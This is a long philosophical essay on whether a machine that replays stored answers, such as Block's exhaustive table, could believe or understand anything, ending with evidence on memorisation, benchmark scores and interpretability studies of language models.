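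Dispositionalists and representationalists also disagree about people. In a 1956 study, people sorted playing cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the delay by the form of the belief, since someone who sees a spade has to translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart". They say that a dispositionalist can only report that some sorters are disposed to be slow. The robot could be slow as well, if its makers stored a longer pause in its tables. It would then have the disposition without the cause that, on their view, makes the disposition a sign of belief.

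A table could reproduce any reaction times that psychologists might measure, so the measurements can't prove that people have sentences in their heads, but they are still evidence for it. We would still have to explain why the robot's makers chose that pause, and they were probably copying someone who needed the time.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a condition that may exclude too much. They say that the laws of psychology determine which relation to a symbol counts as believing. One such law concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In one experiment, people did a dull task and then agreed to tell others that it was fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later rated the task more highly than those paid $20, apparently because $1 was too little to excuse lying. But it is hard to see why a Martian that would never change its mind for such a reason should have no beliefs. The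 tables fail even without this condition, so dropping it would still exclude them.

### What a table entry is about

A table entry could both cue an output and be about something. Theories of *content* explain what makes an inner state about beer rather than about cider or nothing at all. They don't by themselves explain which states are beliefs, but a state must be about beer to be the belief that there is beer.

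Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from signals. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F, for someone with background knowledge *k*, only if

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

In other words, the signal makes something certain that wasn't certain without it. Suppose that someone types two random digits into the fixed recording and it prints 7. The probability that her digits add up to 7 is still 8 in 100, so the recording's 7 carries no information about her question. When the addition table prints 7, the probability rises from 8 in 100 to 1, so its 7 carries the information that her digits add up to 7. No signal can carry the information that 3+4 is 7, because that was already certain.

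The robot has a stronger claim to beliefs about beer than to beliefs about sums. If its eyes are reliable, its state after it sees beer in the fridge carries the information that beer is there. An entry filled in beforehand, such as the name of the aunt's husband, carries only information its makers had. If they invented the aunt, she has no husband for the entry to carry information about. If a reliable process copied a real aunt, the entry may carry her husband's name, whether people or a compiler did the copying.

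Believing differs from carrying information, because people often believe falsehoods, but nobody can carry the information that there is beer when there isn't. Dretske therefore argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state represents beer if learning has given it control of some behaviour because it carried information about beer. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and because it can fail to do so, false beliefs are possible. Neither table has learned anything, so none of its states has acquired a function in this way. An awkward consequence is that an exact copy of a creature that had learned would at first represent nothing, like Swampman. Dretske's best reply is that a thing's function often depends on its past, regardless of what it can do now.

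Fodor wanted a theory of content that doesn't depend on history. Suppose that beer causes a certain state in the aunt, and that a bottle of cider in poor light occasionally causes it too. The theory has to explain why the state means "beer" and not "beer or cider". In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor answers that the cider link depends on the beer link, but not the other way around. Cider causes the state only by being mistaken for beer, so if beer didn't cause it, cider wouldn't either, whereas beer would still cause it if cider stopped doing so. He calls this relation *asymmetric dependence*, and it is entirely counterfactual.

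In the tables, neither link depends on the other. If an engineer deletes every entry in which the robot sees beer and says "beer", the entries in which it sees cider and says "beer" are still there. A defender can correctly reply that the makers would never have written those entries if the aunt hadn't called beer "beer", but that dependence is a fact about how the table was made. Fodor meant dependence that holds whatever the past was like, so by his standard nothing in either table means beer. The makers' intentions can give the table's words a meaning, in the same way that a writer's intentions give meaning to the words in a cookery book.

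For Millikan, what a state represents depends on what the earlier states it descends from did for the animals that used them, not on what would happen if things were different today. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts that pumped explain why there are hearts now. Similarly, a honeybee's dance represents nectar in a certain place because such dances helped earlier bees when nectar was there.

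The tables have no ancestors of that kind, but they have makers, and a tool can get its function from its maker's purpose. If a team only wants to imitate the aunt, the entries have the function of matching her movements, and the robot succeeds if it walks to the fridge whenever she would, even if someone has emptied it. Suppose instead that a family has a table computed, perhaps with identical entries, so that the robot can take over her housekeeping. Walking to an empty fridge is then a failure, and there is a better case for saying that something in the robot represents beer.

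Many people will find it incredible that two identical robots could differ in whether they believe anything. The best reply is that perfect copies often differ because of their past. A flawless forgery, for example, is physically identical to a real banknote but is not money. Historical theories hold that belief is like money in this respect, while counterfactual theories hold that it is more like fragility, which depends on what would happen if an object were struck.

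The next table shows whether each machine believes anything about beer or sums, according to each theory. For the three theories of content, it shows instead whether any of the machine's states is about such things in the way a belief would have to be. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from the theory but its author doesn't state it.

| Theory | Fixed recording | Table written by people | Table computed from a model | Stated or inferred |
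|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to behave | No | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
| Dispositions to act, feel and think | No | In between | In between | Inferred |
| Intentional stance | No | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
| Causal roles | No | No, unless one entry can be a whole system of beliefs | No, with the same exception | Inferred for Lewis; Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson state a "no" for a table in place of a brain |
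| Stored sentences used in inference | No | No | No | Inferred |
| Information and learning (historical in part) | No | No | No | Inferred |
| Asymmetric dependence (counterfactual) | No | No | No | Inferred |
| Function from the past (historical) | No | Depends on the makers' purpose | Depends on the makers' purpose | Inferred |

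## What understanding requires beyond right answers

A child whose house has burned down may know that faulty wiring started the fire because her father, who knows the cause, told her. But if she has no idea how wiring could set fire to anything, she doesn't understand why the house burned down. Duncan Pritchard uses a case like this to argue that someone can know the cause of an event without understanding why it happened. So even if a machine that only replays recorded answers had beliefs, it might still understand nothing.

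Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, report that philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, because one person can see more of the connections than another. This counts against an exhaustive table, because its answers aren't connected to one another inside the machine. But on some accounts, understanding is no harder than belief. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and so as requiring belief. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such accounts to machines by allowing inner representations that aren't beliefs. A machine could then understand how objects fall without believing anything about them.

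### A longer pole, a longer shadow

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. If *h* is the pole's height, φ the sun's angle and *s* the shadow's length, then

*s* = *h* ÷ tan φ.

According to Carl Hempel's influential theory, to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, which shows that it was to be expected. Woodward's *Explanation* describes a well-known problem for this theory. Anyone who knows two of the following can work out the third: a pole's height, the length of its shadow and the sun's angle. So one can deduce from the shadow's length and the sun's angle that the pole is 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high.

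Woodward argues that an explanation has to convey what the outcome depends on. If someone made the pole 12 metres high, the shadow would be 12 metres long. If the shadow shrank because the sun rose higher, the pole's height would not change. Hitchcock and Woodward say that the "if" refers to an idealised intervention, which can affect the shadow only by changing the pole. A workman who puts up a taller pole but finishes in the evening has not made such an intervention, because the lower sun also lengthens the shadow.

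Woodward (1997) holds that a good explanation lets us answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a billiard cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which passes some of it to the next ball it hits. Without the chalk, the balls would have rolled just as they did, but if the cue ball's momentum had been different, they would have gone elsewhere. A complete record of what touched what would include both the chalk and the momentum, but it wouldn't show which of them affected where the balls went.

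Woodward's account is about explanations, but Chen and colleagues report that he also thinks "seeing" or "grasping" a connection means being able to answer such questions. By this standard, the child would begin to understand the fire if she could say whether it would still have started with the electricity off.

### The pole and the machine

Woodward's questions are about what would have happened to a shadow, a ball or a house. The dispute about replaying machines has mostly been about what a machine would have printed if someone had typed something else. The two are easy to confuse because someone can type one of Woodward's questions into the machine.

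A fixed recording could play the sentence "If the pole had been 12 metres high, the shadow would have been 12 metres long." The sentence is true and is about a case that didn't occur, but the recording would have played it even if someone had asked about trains. By contrast, a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but it gives no information about what would happen to the room if someone opened a window.

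Woodward points out that graphs and diagrams can show what depends on what. Anyone who can read a printed graph of shadow length against pole height can use it to answer hundreds of questions about the pole, but nobody thinks the graph understands shadows. Something that understood shadows would also have to find the right answer when asked a question.

The exhaustive table can answer what-if questions. Suppose its makers imitate a physics teacher instead of Block's aunt, and store good replies to "What if the pole had been 12 metres high?", "And if the sun had been lower?" and "Would it have mattered if the pole was red?" If understanding consists in giving the right answers to such questions, the table understands shadows as well as the teacher does. Woodward's account of explanation doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the information an explanation must convey, not what it takes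 to grasp that information.

### Hills's six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes more fully what someone who understands can do. She thinks that a correct belief about the reason for something isn't enough. One must also have the relationship between the reason and the result under one's control. If *q* is the reason why *p*, then someone who understands why *p* believes that *p* and that *q* is the reason, and in the right circumstances she can:

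1. follow an explanation of why *p* that somebody else gives;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion that *p* from the information that *q*;
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p*′, from similar information, *q*′;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when told that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q*′, when told that *p*′.

In the flagpole example, *p* is that the shadow is 10 metres long, and *q* is that the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees. If *q*′ is that the sun has sunk to 30 degrees, *p*′ is that the shadow is 17.3 metres long. The child whose house burned down has the fifth ability, because she can name the cause when someone asks about the fire. But if she hears that a neighbour's wiring is frayed, she can't conclude that the neighbour's house is in danger.

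A pocket device that divides a height by tan φ and prints the result has at most the third and fourth abilities, since it can't follow an explanation, put one into words or name the cause of a shadow. The physics teacher's table prints a suitable reply in all six cases. Judged by performance alone, the table is well ahead of the device, even though only the device does the calculation.

Some philosophers might accept that result. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that we should judge whether someone knows something by the process behind her belief, but whether she understands it by what she has achieved. If an achievement is just a set of right answers, the way the table finds its replies may count against its knowing anything, but not against its understanding. However, in virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's abilities,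 an achievement is usually a success that comes from someone's own ability, as an archer's hit comes from her skill. On that definition, whether the replies are the table's achievement still depends on how it produces them.

### Whose inference it is

Hills's third and fourth abilities involve drawing a conclusion. A pupil who copies "17.3 metres" from the back of a textbook writes down the right conclusion, but the textbook's author drew it. The table would have these abilities only if it made the inference itself.

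Understanding requires more than giving an answer that depends on the premise. The table prints 17.3 when the judge says the sun is at 30 degrees and 10 when he says it is at 45, but the pupil who copied an answer would also have copied a different one for a different exercise.

Storing a reason doesn't help either. If the judge asks why the shadow is longer, the table can print "Because the sun is lower", but this is just another stored reply. Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise shows why adding statements can't produce an inference. The tortoise accepts two premises, but before it will accept the conclusion, it wants Achilles to write down a third, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. Then it wants a fourth, that if the first three are true, so is the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion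 without writing down another premise.

In *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Nes proposes that someone who consciously infers Q from P has a "connecting thought", in which they sense the fact that P as meaning that Q, in the way that smoke means fire. If every inference needed a conscious thought like this, a machine without experience could infer nothing, whether it computed its answers or looked them up. But Nes's proposal covers only conscious inference, and psychologists also attribute unconscious inferences to people. So the proposal doesn't count against stored answers in particular.

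Hills's idea of control suggests a more modest requirement. To infer the shadow's length from the pole's height, a machine needs some part or procedure that embodies the relationship between them, and its answer must depend on that part as well as on the height. In the pocket device, this is the procedure of dividing by tan φ. If an engineer changes the device to multiply by tan φ instead, it prints 5.8 rather than 17.3 for a 10-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees. Its answers are now wrong at every angle except 45 degrees, in the way we would expect from someone who thought a lower sun casts shorter shadows.

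The table has no such part, because its answers have no shared cause inside it. By this test, the pocket device infers the length of the shadow and the table doesn't. Still, hardly anyone would say that the device understands shadows, since it lacks the other four abilities and presumably the beliefs that Hills requires. Something that understood shadows would need to answer as wide a range of questions as the table does and derive those answers from how poles, light and shadows are related.

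### Looking up square roots

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the table to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. Considering what she can't do helps us judge the comparison.

Suppose all someone can do with square roots is look them up in a list for the whole numbers from 1 to 100. She can say that the square root of 49 is 7, but she has no answer for 50.5, whereas a person who understood square roots would know at once that the answer was a little over 7. She also can't check an entry by multiplying, or work out that doubling the area of a square garden makes each side about 1.4 times as long. An engineer who looks up every square root she needs may be able to do all these things, so looking up answers doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

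The comparison therefore works better against a short list of square roots than against Block's machine, whose complete table of conversations would include good replies to questions about 50.5, the multiplication and the garden. Like the woman, the machine looks things up, but it doesn't make the mistakes that show she lacks understanding.

McDermott objects to the comparison for another reason. It treats one part of a computer as a person, which he calls "misplaced anthropomorphism." He adds that there may be no right part to choose, because computers consist of layers. A program in Java runs on a simulated machine, which looks up the program's instructions much as a clerk looks up entries in a table. Below that, another machine looks up the instructions that run the simulated one. If looking things up at any level ruled out understanding, no ordinary program could understand anything.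 The woman also knows that she is using a list, but McDermott says that nothing in the table's states corresponds to a memory of having looked up a reply.

This is a good reply to the comparison, but one can restate the complaint without putting a person inside the machine. A Java program can find square roots by guessing a number, multiplying it by itself and adjusting the guess. The machine running it may only look up instructions, but the program still connects square roots with multiplication. Nothing at any level of the exhaustive table makes this connection.

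### The complaint about Searle's room

McDermott makes the same charge against John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's 1980 story, a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a book of instructions. Searle argues that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program, because it does nothing the man doesn't do.

Searle's objection is broader than Block's. Block objects to one way of producing replies, and leaves open whether a machine with richer processing could think. Searle objects that the rules identify symbols only by their shapes, and that following such rules doesn't teach anyone what the symbols mean. The instruction book could tell the man to take notes, combine them and work out each reply by a long procedure, with all the inner connections that the table lacks, and in Searle's view he would still understand no Chinese. If Searle is right,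 the objection also applies to the pocket device and to any program that models the aunt's mind.

A common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole book and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say the process he carries out could still involve understanding that he doesn't notice. Even if they are right, they don't have to say the same about a man who has memorised Block's table, because they can hold that understanding requires a process with the right structure.

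### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular system understands a particular target. In Searle's story, the system could be the man or the whole room, and they allow that a system may understand something that none of its parts does. Specifying the target matters too, because someone could understand the Chinese words for "square root" without knowing much about square roots, or the other way round.

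They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores observations for a limited number of times. EQUATION calculates

*d* = ½*gt*²,

where *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. In their example, LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist they call Dr Benchmark thinks that performance is at least part of what understanding consists in, so he ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because of what it has inside.

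On what Chen and colleagues call *model-based* accounts, understanding depends on a system's inner representations and procedures. EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on these accounts because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding is a matter of performance. The reviewers say that EQUATION can do better on these accounts too, because it can produce an answer for a time that isn't recorded in LOOK-UP.

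This works only because LOOK-UP has gaps. If both programs accept times up to ten seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, a table with 100 entries covers every possible input, and EQUATION can't answer any question that the table can't. An engineer could make both programs accept hundredths of a second, leaving 900 blanks in the table, but then she would be testing two altered machines. Someone who wants an ability-based account to rank EQUATION above an exhaustive table has to count what the programs could do after such changes, or require them to make their own inferences.

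Model-based accounts have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. We might hesitate to say she understands the law, so the right internal structure may not be enough for understanding if it doesn't guide what a person does.

*Hybrid* accounts combine inner structure with ability. Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, for example, treats understanding as a kind of compression. McDermott mentions a similar proposal by Dowe and Hájek, who wanted to limit programs taking Turing's test to a reasonable size, so that they had to compress information about the world. EQUATION meets such a requirement because one short formula replaces any number of entries, while Block's table fails it. But compression isn't enough for understanding either. Woodward points out that classifying things also compresses information.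 If you know that an animal is a polar bear, you can conclude that it is white and has a backbone, but you may not know why.

Chen and colleagues also consider two requirements that one could add to any of these accounts. One concerns a system's history. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, it has a direct connection with falling objects, but the reviewers think that saying it understands gravity would still be too generous. Even the right history can't connect a table's entries with one another.

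The other requirement is experience. The reviewers quote Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't had certain experiences, not that she can't define the word. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* similarly objects that the abilities Hills describes can't account for the importance of first-person experience in reaching moral understanding. Perhaps a machine without feelings couldn't understand grief however well it answered questions about it, but that would be equally true of a machine that worked out its answers instead of replaying them.

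The disagreement between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode matters more for the exhaustive table. Teachers put unfamiliar questions in exams because a pupil who answers one correctly has probably worked it out. Pupils can't memorise the answer to everything a teacher might ask, so their correct answers are good evidence of understanding, but an exhaustive table's are not evidence at all because it has a stored answer to every question. Someone who tests people's understanding with Woodward's questions and Hills's abilities can therefore still deny that the table understands anything, unless she defines understanding as passing the test. For any other machine, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the answers it could have stored.

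## What machines that can exist replay and what they compute

A machine's right answers are good evidence that it worked them out only if it couldn't have stored all the answers it might have needed. We can estimate how much storage Block's conversational table would need.

### The size of a single turn

McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at each turn. A keyboard offers 94 visible characters and a space, so the number of possible remarks is

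95^500 ≈ 7.3 × 10^988.

Almost all of these are gibberish, so McDermott limits the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with no more than 85 words in a turn, 40 characters for names and other new words, and ten punctuation marks. This leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks. For comparison, the Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, and physicists doubt that ordinary ideas of space apply below it. The observable universe has room for about 2 × 10^185 cubes with sides of that length. Even if each cube could hold a whole reply, the replies for the first turn would fill about 10^182 universes.

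For fifty turns, the number of possible histories is

(3.3 × 10^367)^50 ≈ 10^18,376.

The figure in McDermott's paper, 10^17,500, is too small by a factor of about 10^876, but none of his arguments depends on the difference. With the corrected figure, recording which node is active takes about 61,000 bits instead of 58,000, which is still less than eight kilobytes.

These figures leave out timing. A judge who asks for 347+702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203 will expect a longer pause before the second answer, so each stored reply needs a schedule for printing its characters. The schedules lengthen the entries but don't increase their number. But a judge could also type the same line slowly and then quickly, and ask which was which. The table would then need separate entries for different typing rhythms. McDermott avoids this by giving the machine each remark only when it is complete.

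Block can again reply that his table only has to be logically possible. The estimates still affect what we can infer about a real machine that has just held a long conversation.

### Half a minute of memorised talk

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing Turing's test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks it would be perverse to deny intelligence to a real machine that passed. He says people who reject the test treat intelligence like a cold, which has a hidden cause and which a child can fake to stay home from school, while people who accept the test treat it like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say they are only pretending to be fluent.

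To defend the inference from passing to thinking, Shieber first has to get from the replies a judge has seen to those she hasn't. He compares her questions to darts thrown at random at a board that is partly red. If most of a large number of darts hit red, most of the board is probably red. Suppose a machine has a general capacity if it would answer at least half of all possible questions suitably, and the judge wants good answers to more than three quarters of *k* questions chosen at random. The chance that a machine without the capacity will satisfy her is less than

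e^(−*k*/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 140 million for 300. The judge is in effect estimating counterfactual robustness by sampling, so her result covers only the set of questions she samples from. If she asks only about the weather, she learns nothing about how the machine would handle sums.

An exhaustive table has this capacity too, so Shieber also needs to rule out tables. If a conversation carries *n* bits of information, there are 2^*n* ways it could go, and a table needs at least one bit of storage for each. A store of *N* bits can therefore cover a conversation of at most log₂ *N* bits. Shieber assumes that people speak 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and one bit to a character, since much of English is predictable. That comes to about 16.7 bits a second. If every Planck-sized volume in a store the size of the universe held one bit, the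 store would hold about 2^610 bits. The longest conversation it could cover is then

610 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 36.6 seconds.

More storage would barely lengthen the test. A store with ten times the radius would have a thousand times the volume, but it would add only 0.6 seconds.

In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes account of the time that signals need to travel. An entry on the far side of the universe is useless if the test will be over billions of years before it arrives. If light has to reach the edge of the store and return during the test, the largest useful store has a radius of 13.5 light seconds, about ten times the distance to the moon. The limit then no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. The supplement to the paper also gives results for other assumptions:

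| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit in each Planck volume, travel time ignored | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, with time for a signal to reach the edge and return | 26.9 seconds |
| As above, but with capacity limited by surface area, as some work on quantum gravity suggests | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

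Arguably, only the judge's words need branches, since the table has one fixed reply to each remark. If she did half the talking, the limit would roughly double, from 36.6 seconds to 73, which is still too short for much of a test.

Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines fails. He is right about machines that store a separate reply for every conversation history, but his limit doesn't apply to a machine that shares entries between histories, like McDermott's branch with a storage location for the judge's name, or to one that mixes stock phrases with a little calculation. A machine that replied sensibly to anything for an hour would have to use the same parts in many different conversations, though it needn't use them as a believer would. Shieber says in the earlier paper that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

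His argument therefore supports inferring how a machine works inside from its behaviour. It can't be used to define thought, because the inference depends on physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the same conversation would be no evidence against the machine using a table of recorded answers.

### How storage grows

The difference between looking up an answer and working it out is easiest to see when a task gets longer. To add bigger numbers, the machine with the exhaustive table needs an entry for every pair of numbers, while the computing machine applies the same eight lines to more columns.

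| Digits in each number | Entries in the exhaustive table | Columns of binary digits to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 34 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 67 |

Each extra digit multiplies the table's size by 100, so the table grows *exponentially*, while the computing machine gains only three or four columns. Growth is *polynomial* if it stays within some fixed power of the task's length, such as its square. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial growth as the boundary between tasks that are practical at large sizes and tasks that aren't.

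A finite table of recorded answers could pass a Turing test with a time limit, so the task is computable. Anyone who argues that no computer could pass would have to argue that every program capable of passing needs something like the table's resources. Nobody has proved or disproved this, but people are good evidence against it, since they can talk for hours using roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections.

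Some critics of Searle's Chinese room go further and say that a program small enough to exist could pass only if it contained representations of concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, and that such a program would understand what it said. The first claim is plausible, because the program must have some way to produce the answers it doesn't store. The second would be strange if it meant that slow storage growth itself makes a program understand, since a pocket calculator's storage grows slowly too. It is better to treat slow growth as a sign that a machine uses shared parts, and then to find out what those parts do.

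### Language models and Block's machine

A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train a model by adjusting its *parameters*, often billions of numbers, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of text.

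People wrote most of the text that language models are trained on, which raises the question of whether a model only replays their words. Millière and Buckner (2024) compare language models with Block's machine in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* and call for more research into how the models work internally.

No model can store a separate answer for every possible text. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for even a trillion parameters. But people type hardly any of those texts. A model that had stored good answers to the questions people usually ask could seem to understand them, just as a recording of the right answers could pass an arithmetic exam whose questions never changed. So we can't tell from this calculation how much of a model's success on ordinary questions comes from storage.

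Pelczar, an input-output functionalist, holds that a robot whose artificial brain descended from today's GPT models would share your beliefs if it responded to every input as your brain would. He doesn't think we can yet conclude that existing models think, though he reports that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that they do. For Pelczar, the relevant evidence is how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A mainstream functionalist also needs evidence of dependence inside the model, which researchers can get by changing its inner states.

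### What a model would have said

The exhaustive addition table would have printed 8 if someone had typed 3+5. A language model often has no single reply it would have given, because the system usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the same text produces the same reply, at least approximately.

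Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends a simple account of what a model might have said. To find out how it might have answered another question, ask it that question. If *x* is the prompt that someone typed, *y* the reply and *x*\* the other prompt, then the probability that the model would have given the reply *y*\* is

P(*y*\* | *x*\*),

and the actual reply, *y*, makes no difference to it.

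Two other groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, keep the random part of the process fixed and change only the prompt. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a model says yes to one wording of a question 50% of the time and to another wording 60% of the time, and otherwise says no. If someone tries the first wording and gets a yes, the simple account gives a 60% chance that the second would also have brought a yes. If we hold the random part fixed as these researchers do, a yes is certain, because the second wording only makes a yes more likely.

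Beckers thinks the second method builds in a preference for replies close to the actual one. This helps researchers compare models using few samples, but hinders them when they are looking for a small change to a prompt that would have changed the reply. He also considers a more literal reading, in which the exact state of the machine settles in principle what it would have said, because computers produce their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure.

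The simple account is enough to decide whether a model's answers depend on the questions. They do if other questions would have changed the probabilities of its replies. Getting different replies to two questions doesn't prove this. A machine that ignores the sum and prints a random number from 0 to 18 might print 7 for 3+4 and then 8 for 3+5, but both numbers were equally likely each time. To detect this, someone has to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

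### How much models store

A model can sometimes predict text it has never seen from patterns in text it has seen, so correct predictions don't show how much it has memorised. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore trained models on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. From hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on real text, models memorised particular passages until they reached this capacity. With more text, they stored less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

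If the estimate also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each. At Shieber's one bit per character, that text carries about 60 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times what the model can hold. So the model can't have memorised most of its training text. But the amount memorised varies widely between texts, and a model could still store a popular poem, or the answers to a popular test, word for word.

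This experiment measures storage and doesn't directly test either kind of dependence. Storing something also doesn't rule out believing it, as the example of the child who memorised 7×8 showed.

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how storage can make a score misleading. Models have to repair 500 faults from real software projects, and automatic tests check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs.

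The benchmark is supposed to test whether a model's answers depend on its inputs, because different faults need different repairs. But if a model has already seen a problem and its repair, a correct answer is weak evidence that it could have repaired a new fault. The faulty tests make this worse, since a model that remembers the original repair might pass where one that worked out an equally good repair would fail. We therefore can't tell from the score how much the models replay answers, or conclude that replaying is all they do.

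### Rules that nobody explains

A better test of dependence on inputs uses problems whose answers a model is unlikely to have stored. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments. The system has to work out each environment's rules and goal from what happens in it. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.50% among leading models. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's page on that model.

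*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The gap shows that some of the ability belongs to the combination of model and software.

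These results are strong evidence against simple replay. To do well, a system has to respond suitably to the results of its own moves in an environment whose rules it wasn't given. Training on similar puzzles may well help, but learning a method that works on new puzzles isn't the same as storing their solutions. The scores measure only what the systems did, though, so they don't show internal dependence. A program that tried moves and searched for useful patterns might succeed without having anything else we would expect of a believer. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence.

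### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A study of sentences about belief shows how a model's answers can depend on the right features of a question while it remains unclear where those answers come from. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. The oddness disappears if she is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and adding her own comment.

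Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences of this form, made from 200 statements. The models generally accepted them less often than coherent sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the second half didn't raise acceptance, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. When the researchers changed the story so that the speaker was reading aloud, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that wrote out their reasoning first and 40 points for the others. For coherent sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

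Zheng and colleagues varied the sentence and the situation separately, which tested how the models' answers depended on each much more carefully than a single score could. They then asked each model what a speaker would say in various states of evidence and belief, and what state a speaker must be in if she says a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models' written reasoning often recalled a rule about Moore's paradox, and in two of the model families it named Moore in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work out what a speaker must believe.

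Applying a recalled rule to a new sentence is still more than replaying an answer. A student who learned about Moore in a lecture might do the same, and she would have beliefs. But the mismatch matters, because someone who understood why the sentence is odd should be able to reason from the speaker to the sentence and back. The study can't show whether the same inner state produces both kinds of answer, since it didn't look inside the models, and their written reasoning isn't reliable evidence of that either.

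### Texas and a missing 1

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change an internal state and see what effect that has. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for *features*, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a kind of word.

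Researchers had a language model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it gave Austin. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but features for Texas were active inside the model. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model gave Sacramento. So the model had a state for an intermediate conclusion, which an exhaustive table of recorded answers lacks, and the researchers could change that state without changing the word "Dallas". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so association seems to have contributed as well.

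Addition was also a mixture. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit. The second route works like a small lookup table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the only candidate is 95. The model also used the last-digit route when it had to add without being asked to, such as when working out the year of a journal volume. This is lookup, but its entries serve many sums and purposes, like the eight lines in the computing machine's column rule.

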